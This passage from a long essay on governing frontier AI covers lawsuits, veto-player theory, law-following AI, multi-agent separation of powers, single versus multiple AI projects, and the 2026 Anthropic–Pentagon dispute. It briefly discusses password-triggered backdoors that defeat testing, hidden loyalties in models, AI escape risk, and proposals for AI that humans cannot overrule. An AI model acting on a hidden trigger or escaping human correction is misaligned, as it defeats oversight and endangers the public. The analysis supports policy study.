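Private groups can also sue. On 12 November, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). They want to stop the companies from developing AI further, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Private lawsuits do not depend on an attorney general, who may be busy or friendly to the industry. But private plaintiffs under California's unfair-competition law must show that they lost money or property, which is difficult when most of the harm they fear has not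 happened yet.

Courts are fairly independent of AI companies, and elected attorneys general have a motive to sue unpopular ones. A bigger problem is that lawsuits are slow. The suit that broke up AT&T took more than seven years from filing to settlement. Broad laws also give companies little guidance in advance. If a judge rules in 2029 that a company's 2026 test environment was a public nuisance, the company will learn the rule three years too late. A statute with clear standards for testing would be fairer to companies and safer for everyone else.

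### Why legislatures get stuck

In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis explains why such statutes can be hard to pass. Each veto player accepts a new law only if it prefers that law to the existing one. Adding a veto player therefore never increases the number of laws that everyone would accept, and usually reduces it. The reduction is largest when the players want very different things.

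Suppose that a number from 0 to 100 measures how strictly the law regulates AI companies, and that current law stands at 10. A house whose ideal is 30 would accept anything between 10 and 50, because 50 is as far from its ideal as 10 is. A senate whose ideal is 60 would accept anything stricter than the current law. The two could agree on any law up to 50. If a president whose ideal is 15 must also sign, the limit falls to 20. As long as every player wants some tightening, the strictest law they could all accept is just under

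2m − q,

where q is the current law and m is the ideal of the player who wants the least change. If the president's ideal were 5, they could not tighten the law at all. A president at 40 would make no difference, since the house would still be harder to satisfy.

An American federal law needs a majority in the House, usually 60 of the 100 senators, and either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto. By early December 2026, Congress had passed no general law on the safety of frontier models. An AI company needs none of these votes to train a more powerful model, and to stop a bill it needs only one ally among those who can block it. Madison's checks, which make it harder for a government to oppress people, therefore also make it harder for a government to stop a company from oppressing them.

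California has fewer obstacles, but its governor can still veto a bill, as Gavin Newsom did in 2024 with an AI safety bill by state senator Scott Wiener. A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's weaker and narrower replacement. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have signed the original.

Vetoes can also protect good laws from bad ones. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed that provision by 99 votes to 1. If the House had been able to legislate alone, California might never have been able to enforce SB 53. Large companies can benefit from regulation that smaller competitors cannot afford to comply with, and a second chamber or a hostile committee may notice this. Tsebelis did not argue that stable policy is better, and whether it is depends on how good the existing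 policy is.

AI companies' capabilities can double several times while a bill is in committee, so the balance of power can shift even if the law stays the same. The usual defence of vetoes assumes otherwise. One solution is to let an agency update the rules, as New York's new office can do for reporting. Another is to give companies permissions that expire. Parliament could change the East India Company's charter at each renewal because the Company needed Parliament's consent to continue. New York's version is very weak. Large developers must file a new disclosure statement every two years, but it contains little besides their owners, offices and contacts, and the fine for not having one is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid charges.

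### Selling outsiders the best model

Cotra would require companies to let anyone buy any model they use internally, so that a leading company couldn't keep its best model to itself. SB 53 only requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments they make of the catastrophic risks of using their models internally, and the state keeps these summaries confidential. Under Cotra's rule, a bank could use the leader's model to look for its own weaknesses before the leader or anyone else exploited them, and a rival could use the model to catch up.

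The law would have to regulate price and quantity too. AT&T promised in 1913 to connect competitors' customers, but on terms that made the connection much less useful. An AI company could similarly offer its best model at a million dollars an hour. It could also run a million copies for itself while selling outsiders access to only a thousand. A workable rule might reserve a share of the company's computing power for outside customers and require the company to charge them the same price it charges its own departments.

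Selling a dangerous model to anyone who wants it would also be reckless. Giving every customer access to a model that can design a biological weapon would not make the public safer. The company could add safeguards before selling it, but customers would then have a weaker version than the company's own researchers. California alleges that OpenAI leaves out or removes some of its public safeguards when it trains and tests new models. Governments, security companies and approved researchers could get earlier and fuller access than the general public, but somebody would have to choose them, and an official who did so could favour friends.

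Despite these problems, the duty would make it harder to hide a large lead. It would also give the company a reason to make a model safe before using it widely, since the company would soon have to sell that model. Cotra thinks a third party would have to verify compliance. That inspector would need to see which models were running in the company's data centres, because outsiders cannot ask to buy a model they don't know exists.

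### AI that obeys the law

Cotra's other remedy is to make companies train their models to obey the law instead of the company. Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues developed this idea in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They worry about what they call AI henchmen, agents that do whatever their employer wants, legal or not. A human employee ordered to forge a document or shoot a protester may refuse out of conscience or fear of prison.

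O'Keefe and colleagues want developers to build agents that refuse to break at least the most important laws, such as criminal and constitutional law, whoever gives the order. They argue that the law could place duties directly on AI agents without giving them rights. They think the case is especially strong for agents that do the work of government officials, who can do great harm with public power. If agents built this way replaced the soldiers and civil servants who might refuse to support a coup, the agents would also refuse.

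Some developers already publish rules for their models that provide a partial check on power. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model to refuse to help anyone seize illegitimate power, even if the request comes from Anthropic. It compares this to a soldier's refusal to fire on peaceful protesters. OpenAI's Model Spec tells its models to comply with applicable laws, but puts OpenAI's own rules above the instructions of customers and users. These documents show outsiders what a company says it is aiming for. But each company writes its own document, trains the model on it, tests the result and can later change the text.

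Testing alone cannot show that a model will never follow an illegal order. If a model breaks the law in a share p of situations, the chance that it passes n independent tests is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a model passes 3,000 tests without a failure, an inspector can be 95% confident that its failure rate, p, is below about one in a thousand. A system that handles a million orders a day could still commit as many as a thousand illegal acts a day at that rate. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, so it would not help against a model that obeyed the law until the person secretly controlling it typed a password. An inspector would therefore need access to the training data and the model's internal workings, and some way to check that the army or ministry was running the inspected model.

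The inspector should not work for the company or for the officials who will give the orders. A president could weaken a law-following system as easily as a chief executive could, by appointing an inspector who approves anything.

An AI system may also receive orders whose legality is unclear. Suppose a minister tells it to deport a group of migrants, and two courts have disagreed about whether this is legal. If the system refuses whenever it is unsure, it could bring the government to a halt, since lawyers can find some doubt about almost anything. If it acts on its prediction of how the highest court would rule, it may deport people before any court has heard them. A sensible compromise would be to go ahead when a mistake would be easy to reverse and wait for a judge otherwise. A system that only refuses is also less dangerous than one that punishes suspected lawbreakers, which would act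 like the cadi.

Some laws are clear and bad. In eighteenth-century England, stealing goods worth 40 shillings from a house could mean death, so juries often valued the goods at 39. A clerk who followed the law perfectly would have recorded the true price. Laws can also give a ruler nearly unlimited power. In March 1933 the German parliament, surrounded by Nazi stormtroopers, passed an act that let Hitler's government make laws by itself. A law-following AI system would have had to decide whether that vote was valid, and afterwards the government could have made most of Hitler's orders lawful within hours.

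Designers could let an AI system that refuses illegal orders also refuse legal ones that are grossly immoral, as Anthropic does with Claude. But someone would have to define "grossly immoral", and at present the company does. Law is a better source of rules for AI than a chief executive's wishes, at least where elections and courts still work, because citizens have some share in making it and can argue about it in public.

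### Dividing power among AI agents

Separation of powers could also apply to groups of AI agents with different owners. In *AgentCity*, Ruan and Zhang (2026) say that such groups alone plan, carry out and evaluate their work, in ways outsiders cannot follow. In their design, agents debate and vote on the rules for a task and publish them as computer code on a public blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter. Ordinary software then runs within those rules. Humans judge disputes, and every agent has a human owner who receives its rewards and penalties. The agents can set budgets and deadlines, but they cannot change the basic constitution or the standards people use to evaluate them.

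The design relies on people being able to read the coded rules that AI agents vote for, even if the agents' reasoning is impossible to follow. People still may not know why the agents chose those rules or what happens inside each piece of software. Ruan and Zhang also assume that most owners are reasonable and that the system's clerk agents, which draft the code and register members, do their jobs properly.

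A single AI company could undermine the separation if its model powered most of the agents. A hidden loyalty in that model could affect both the voting agents and the clerks, and the human judges might rely on the model too. Montesquieu saw something similar in Venice, where the members of three separate bodies all came from the same nobility.

### A check that nobody can overrule

If AI systems became better than people at spotting illegal orders and corrupt officials, people would be tempted to let them make the final decision. AI leaders argued publicly about a similar idea in November 2026. Axios's *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman both argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming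 Anthropic. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and he distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

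Amodei's distinction is useful, but it is hard to apply when AI is given many tasks. A passenger can tell a self-driving car to stop. A city that lets AI set its school budgets, police patrols and bus routes has handed over only tasks, but after ten years it may have no staff who know how to do them. Whether the AI governs the city then depends on whether the council could take those decisions back in practice.

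An AI system that protects everyone's rights and that nobody can overrule would be another kindly master, even if it never made a bad decision. But a system that one person can change will not restrain that person. An army of law-following drones, for example, offers little protection against a president who can quickly retrain it. One way to avoid both dangers is to require several separate bodies, such as a legislature, a court and an independent inspector, to agree before anyone can change the system's basic rules. By Tsebelis's logic, this would make it harder for a president to remove the ban on obeying illegal orders, but also harder for anyone to correct a mistake in it.

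## Should control of AI be gathered in the state or spread out?

Requiring a legislature, a court and an inspector to approve any change to an AI system's rules makes sense only if divided control is safer than undivided control. Some political thinkers have disagreed, arguing that a country needs one authority to make final decisions. Their successors want a single government or international project to build the most powerful AI.

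### The case for a single authority

The French jurist Jean Bodin published his *Six Books of the Commonwealth* in 1576, four years after Catholics massacred thousands of Protestants in Paris and other towns. He thought the chief mark of sovereignty was the power to make law without anyone else's consent, and that the sovereign could not share this power. He asked who would be left to obey the law if the king, the nobles and the people all made it. Bodin's sovereign still had to respect people's property and normally needed their consent to new taxes.

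In 1642, England's King and Parliament each claimed the right to call out the militia, so a man who obeyed one disobeyed the other. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes blamed the English Civil War on the belief that King, Lords and Commons shared sovereign power. He compared mixed government to a man he had once seen with another man growing out of his side. He also thought it was futile to limit a sovereign, because anyone who could enforce the limit would have to be more powerful, and so would be the real sovereign.

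Hobbes's argument for undivided sovereignty fails if several bodies can block one another but none can command the rest. A court, for example, can free a prisoner without gaining command of the army. The Dutch Republic divided sovereignty among seven provinces and lasted about two centuries. Locke also mocked the idea that people would accept an absolute ruler for protection from one another, comparing it to avoiding polecats and foxes by letting lions eat them. But Hobbes was right that when two authorities claim the same decision, someone has to settle which prevails, and in an emergency there may be little time to do it.

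The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule make a modern version of the argument in *The Executive Unbound* (2010). They argue that legislatures and courts hand power to the executive in a crisis because legislators and judges act too slowly and know too little to manage it. In September 2008, with banks failing, the US Treasury sent Congress a three-page request for $700 billion, which Congress approved within two weeks. Posner and Vermeule don't think this makes presidents dictators, because presidents still face elections and need public trust.

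The bank rescue also shows that a hurried legislature can set conditions. The Treasury had asked Congress to bar courts from reviewing its decisions, but Congress allowed some review and created a panel to oversee the spending. Public opinion can restrain a president only if people know what the president is doing, which they might not if the crisis involved a secret AI system.

Supporters of a state-led AI project also cite speed and danger. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that no start-up could keep superintelligence safe from foreign spies, and he expected the US government to take over building it by about 2028. That November, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended an AI programme like the Manhattan Project. A 2023 proposal by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis would instead have many countries share one secure laboratory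 and ban similar work everywhere else.

A national project would stop American companies from racing one another, but the commission wanted one to beat China, so the project could make the race between countries worse. The shared laboratory would end both races if every capable country joined and none cheated. The Soviet Union's rejection of international ownership of nuclear energy in 1946 shows how hard it would be to reach such an agreement.

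### The case for many centres of power

Madison wrote that government would need no controls if angels governed people. A national project would give the most capable AI to a government that already has soldiers, police and prosecutors. For much the same reason, Forethought estimates that most of the likely routes to extreme concentration of power involve a head of government.

Secrecy would make things worse, because legislators could not easily question a classified project and its staff could go to prison for talking to journalists. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson argued in late 2024 that merging the leading Western AI projects would probably be a mistake, mainly because it would concentrate so much power. They were less sure how it would affect racing and security.

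Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, would spread power beyond states and companies. They argue that regulators treat AI as a product, a platform or infrastructure, and so miss that some advanced systems have themselves become centres of power. Their framework has four actors: the people, the state, enterprises and these AI systems (the "gorilla" of the title). They track five kinds of power among these actors: economic, epistemic (over what people know), narrative (over the stories they hear), authoritative and physical. They propose a federal design with many centres of authority, in which the four actors check one another.

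The list of powers is useful because a company can be weak in one and strong in another. A chatbot company has no police force, but its product may shape what half a country knows about an election. An antitrust authority that looked only at prices would overlook this influence.

Counting AI as an actor is riskier. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues mean only that these systems have the effects of an institution, not that they are persons. But an actor needs a motive to check another, and an AI system's motives depend largely on whoever trained it. If a ministry relied on a company's model to audit that company, the framework would count the company and its model as two actors when they might be only one. The design also presupposes a liberal democracy that can already distribute power, as Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues acknowledge.

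### Racing against concentration

The more projects there are, the harder it is for any one of them to dominate. But each extra project is another place where a dangerous model could escape or be stolen, and rivals have a reason to skimp on safety to finish first. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models such a race and finds that extra teams can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. In the model, the danger also grows when teams know more about one another's progress, which counts against the hope that openness will calm a race.

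A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Let *a* be the chance that any one project causes a catastrophe by accident or through theft, and *c* the chance that the people in charge of a sole project use it to seize power. Suppose that with *n* equal projects the second danger falls to *c*/*n*, because the others can resist. For small risks, the total is roughly

an + c/n,

which is lowest when *n* is the square root of *c*/*a*. The table uses invented figures. In every column *c* is 16%. Alignment is fairly easy in the first and third columns, where *a* is 1%, and hard in the second, where *a* is 4%. In the third column, progress is so fast that whichever project leads can overpower the rest, so extra projects do nothing to reduce the 16%.

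| Number of projects | Easy alignment, slow progress | Hard alignment, slow progress | Easy alignment, fast progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 17% | 20% | 17% |
| 2 | 10% | 16% | 18% |
| 4 | 8% | 20% | 20% |
| 8 | 10% | 34% | 24% |

Slow progress and easy alignment favour several projects, because competitors have time to catch up and the main danger comes from people. Hard alignment favours fewer projects. With fast progress, a single project has the lowest risk by a small margin, and nearly all of its 17% risk is that its own leaders seize power. If fast progress came with hard alignment, the case for a single project would be stronger, since each additional project would add 4 percentage points of risk without removing any.

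The calculation leaves out the pressure to cut corners, which would make each project more dangerous as the number of projects grew. Including it would favour having fewer. The calculation also treats *c* as fixed, although *c* depends on who runs the project. If outside inspectors, a legislature and several countries all had to approve a single project's major decisions, and this cut *c* from 16% to 4%, its risk would be 5%, less than anything in the table. If the project answered only to a president, *c* might be well above 16%. People who favour a single project therefore need to explain who could stop it. They also need to know that progress will be fast or alignment hard, and researchers disagree about both.

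### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused a demand from the American military, and the government tried to shut it out of federal work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out how this happened. Defence and intelligence agencies had used its model Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military use always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and the Defense Department still gave the company a security clearance and one of its 2025 AI contracts.

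In late 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats conflicted, because the first implied that Anthropic endangered national security and the second that it was essential to it.

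Amodei publicly refused on the 26th. The next afternoon, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth accused the company of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Hegseth also announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft work for the military and supply Anthropic with computing power, so the order, taken literally, could have left the company unable to run its models. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. A day later, one of his under secretaries sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

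Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to choose targets by itself, and that lawmakers did not anticipate what AI can do with Americans' data when they wrote surveillance law. The government replied that elected leaders and the people they appoint should decide how the military fights, within the law. The under secretary, Emil Michael, also said Anthropic had told officials they would have to call the company in real time for an exception. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses.

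Hegseth had used two different laws, so two courts heard the case, and they disagreed. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the government. Lin also found that the designation did not fit the law, which concerns adversaries who might sabotage military systems. Anthropic had given unrebutted evidence that it could not alter or shut down a model once the military had installed it. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

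A month later a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), wrote for the majority that the Department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its opinions. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years, and the Department had kept buying from it until the talks collapsed. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law did not authorise the designation.

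Katsas's timeline is good evidence that Anthropic's campaigning did not by itself provoke the Department, and a customer is surely free to stop buying. But the timeline doesn't explain why the Department needed to do more than stop buying, especially as Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Katsas and Neomi Rao, the other judge in the majority, worried at the hearing in May that Claude was an unpredictable "black box". The government had conceded in Lin's court, however, that Claude's technology was no riskier in this respect than any other company's.

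The two rulings partly support Posner and Vermeule. In April the Washington court refused to suspend the designation, saying that it should not manage the military's AI supply during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But Lin ruled against the government on much the same facts.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably grant it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive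 in three major cases since 2018.

The Pentagon moved to replace Claude without waiting for the courts. By June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that the change was nearly complete for classified work.

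### A check or a private veto?

Anthropic was not a veto player, because the Pentagon did not need its consent. Hegseth told Amodei that the Department had many other suppliers. Anthropic also could not see what the military asked Claude to do. Writers on both sides have overstated its power. Thayer describes a supplier that reserves control over military uses, while McGarry (2026), in *Democracy in Artificial Intelligence*, defends Anthropic for wanting to keep a technical ability to restrain the government. According to the evidence in Lin's court, Anthropic had only a contract term, another of Madison's "parchment barriers", which it could not monitor or enforce once the model was installed.

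Michael's complaint about exceptions is more serious. If officers had to call a company during an operation, an unelected executive would be making a military decision. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy, but a contract that required such calls would be bad. Anthropic could avoid the problem by settling every permitted use in advance.

The complaint would also be stronger if Anthropic had no real competitors. Suppose one company had the only AI able to defend the country's networks, and its chief executive refused to let the government use it to help an ally under attack. Voters could not remove the chief executive, and the government would have no other supplier. Signs of such dependence appeared even in 2026. Within weeks of the ban, White House officials were discussing cooperation on Anthropic's new Mythos model, and the National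 Security Agency had begun using it, according to news reports.

A company's refusal restrains the state much less when the government has other suppliers. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Spreading AI among many companies protects the public from any one of them, but it also makes each company easier for the government to replace. If all the leading developers had refused together, they might have forced the Pentagon to give way, but Hegseth's objection to unelected executives would have been much harder to answer.

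McGarry, whose organisation's foundation filed a brief supporting Anthropic, borrows an argument from Alexis de Tocqueville, the nineteenth-century French writer on American democracy. Tocqueville thought that associations, including commercial ones, protect everyone's freedom when they defend their own rights, because a government can crush a lone citizen much more easily than an association. This fits the Anthropic case fairly well. The company had lawyers, money and a public platform, and it sued the government in two courts. It said the designation had cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but it still filed for a share offering in October. A start-up with one large government customer would probably have accepted the government's terms.

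Refusing to take part is also easier to justify than trying to direct what others do. A doctor who refuses to assist at executions restrains the state slightly without governing anybody, and the state can find another doctor. Anthropic's position was close to this, though its terms would also have limited how the military used Claude after buying it. Its refusal was a legitimate but weak check. It could not stop the military from using AI for surveillance, but it made the issue public.

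Neither Anthropic nor Hegseth was the right party to settle the issue permanently. Anthropic could change the limits in its terms, and "all lawful uses" leaves the limits to existing law, which the executive often interprets in secret. Congress could write rules on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons that would bind every supplier and every president.

### When the state and a company act as one

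Supporters of state control fear an unaccountable company and their opponents fear an unaccountable government, but both have reason to fear a partnership between the two. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes an intimate relationship between the military and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The Intercept had to sue to get the records behind the article, so legislators and voters could not easily have found this out for themselves.

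*The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) criticises the habit of describing states and AI companies as enemies. It lists ways each can weaken the other. A government can impose audits, restrict exports or cut off electricity, and a company can move abroad or keep its models' workings secret. But each can also strengthen the other. A government can shield a company from antitrust cases and give it priority for chips and energy, while the company supplies the government with surveillance, weapons and persuasive propaganda. The paper's examples come from the United States, the European Union, China and Russia, so it is less useful to a small country that depends on foreign AI.

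These forms of help can reinforce one another. A government that relies on a company's surveillance tools has a reason to protect it from competitors, and the protected company can afford to build better tools. Neither then has much reason to expose the other's abuses. Economists warn of the same collusion between a president and a legislature, but a government and an AI company can also use military secrecy to hide their bargain. A national AI project run through one favoured contractor would come close to formalising this arrangement.

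In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty survives only in a corridor between a state that is too weak and one that is too strong for society to control. A state that is too weak leaves people at the mercy of feuds, warlords or oppressive customs, while one that society can't control becomes despotic. In the corridor, the state and society both grow stronger, each forced to keep up with the other. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

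Their theory has two weaknesses. Nobody can measure the corridor's edges, so it is easier to say afterwards that a country left the corridor than to warn a country that is about to leave. The theory also divides the world into state and society, and a frontier AI company does not fit neatly into either. Anthropic acted as part of society when it resisted the Pentagon, but a company that sold the Pentagon the means to watch everyone would strengthen the state against society.

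The Red Queen effect still suggests that asking whether oversight keeps up with executive power is more useful than asking who should own the most powerful AI. Governments need enough expertise and authority to inspect AI companies and stop a dangerous project, and a country without them already depends on the companies' restraint. But whenever the executive gains power, those who oversee it must gain power too, which is another reason to give legislatures and courts the best AI too.
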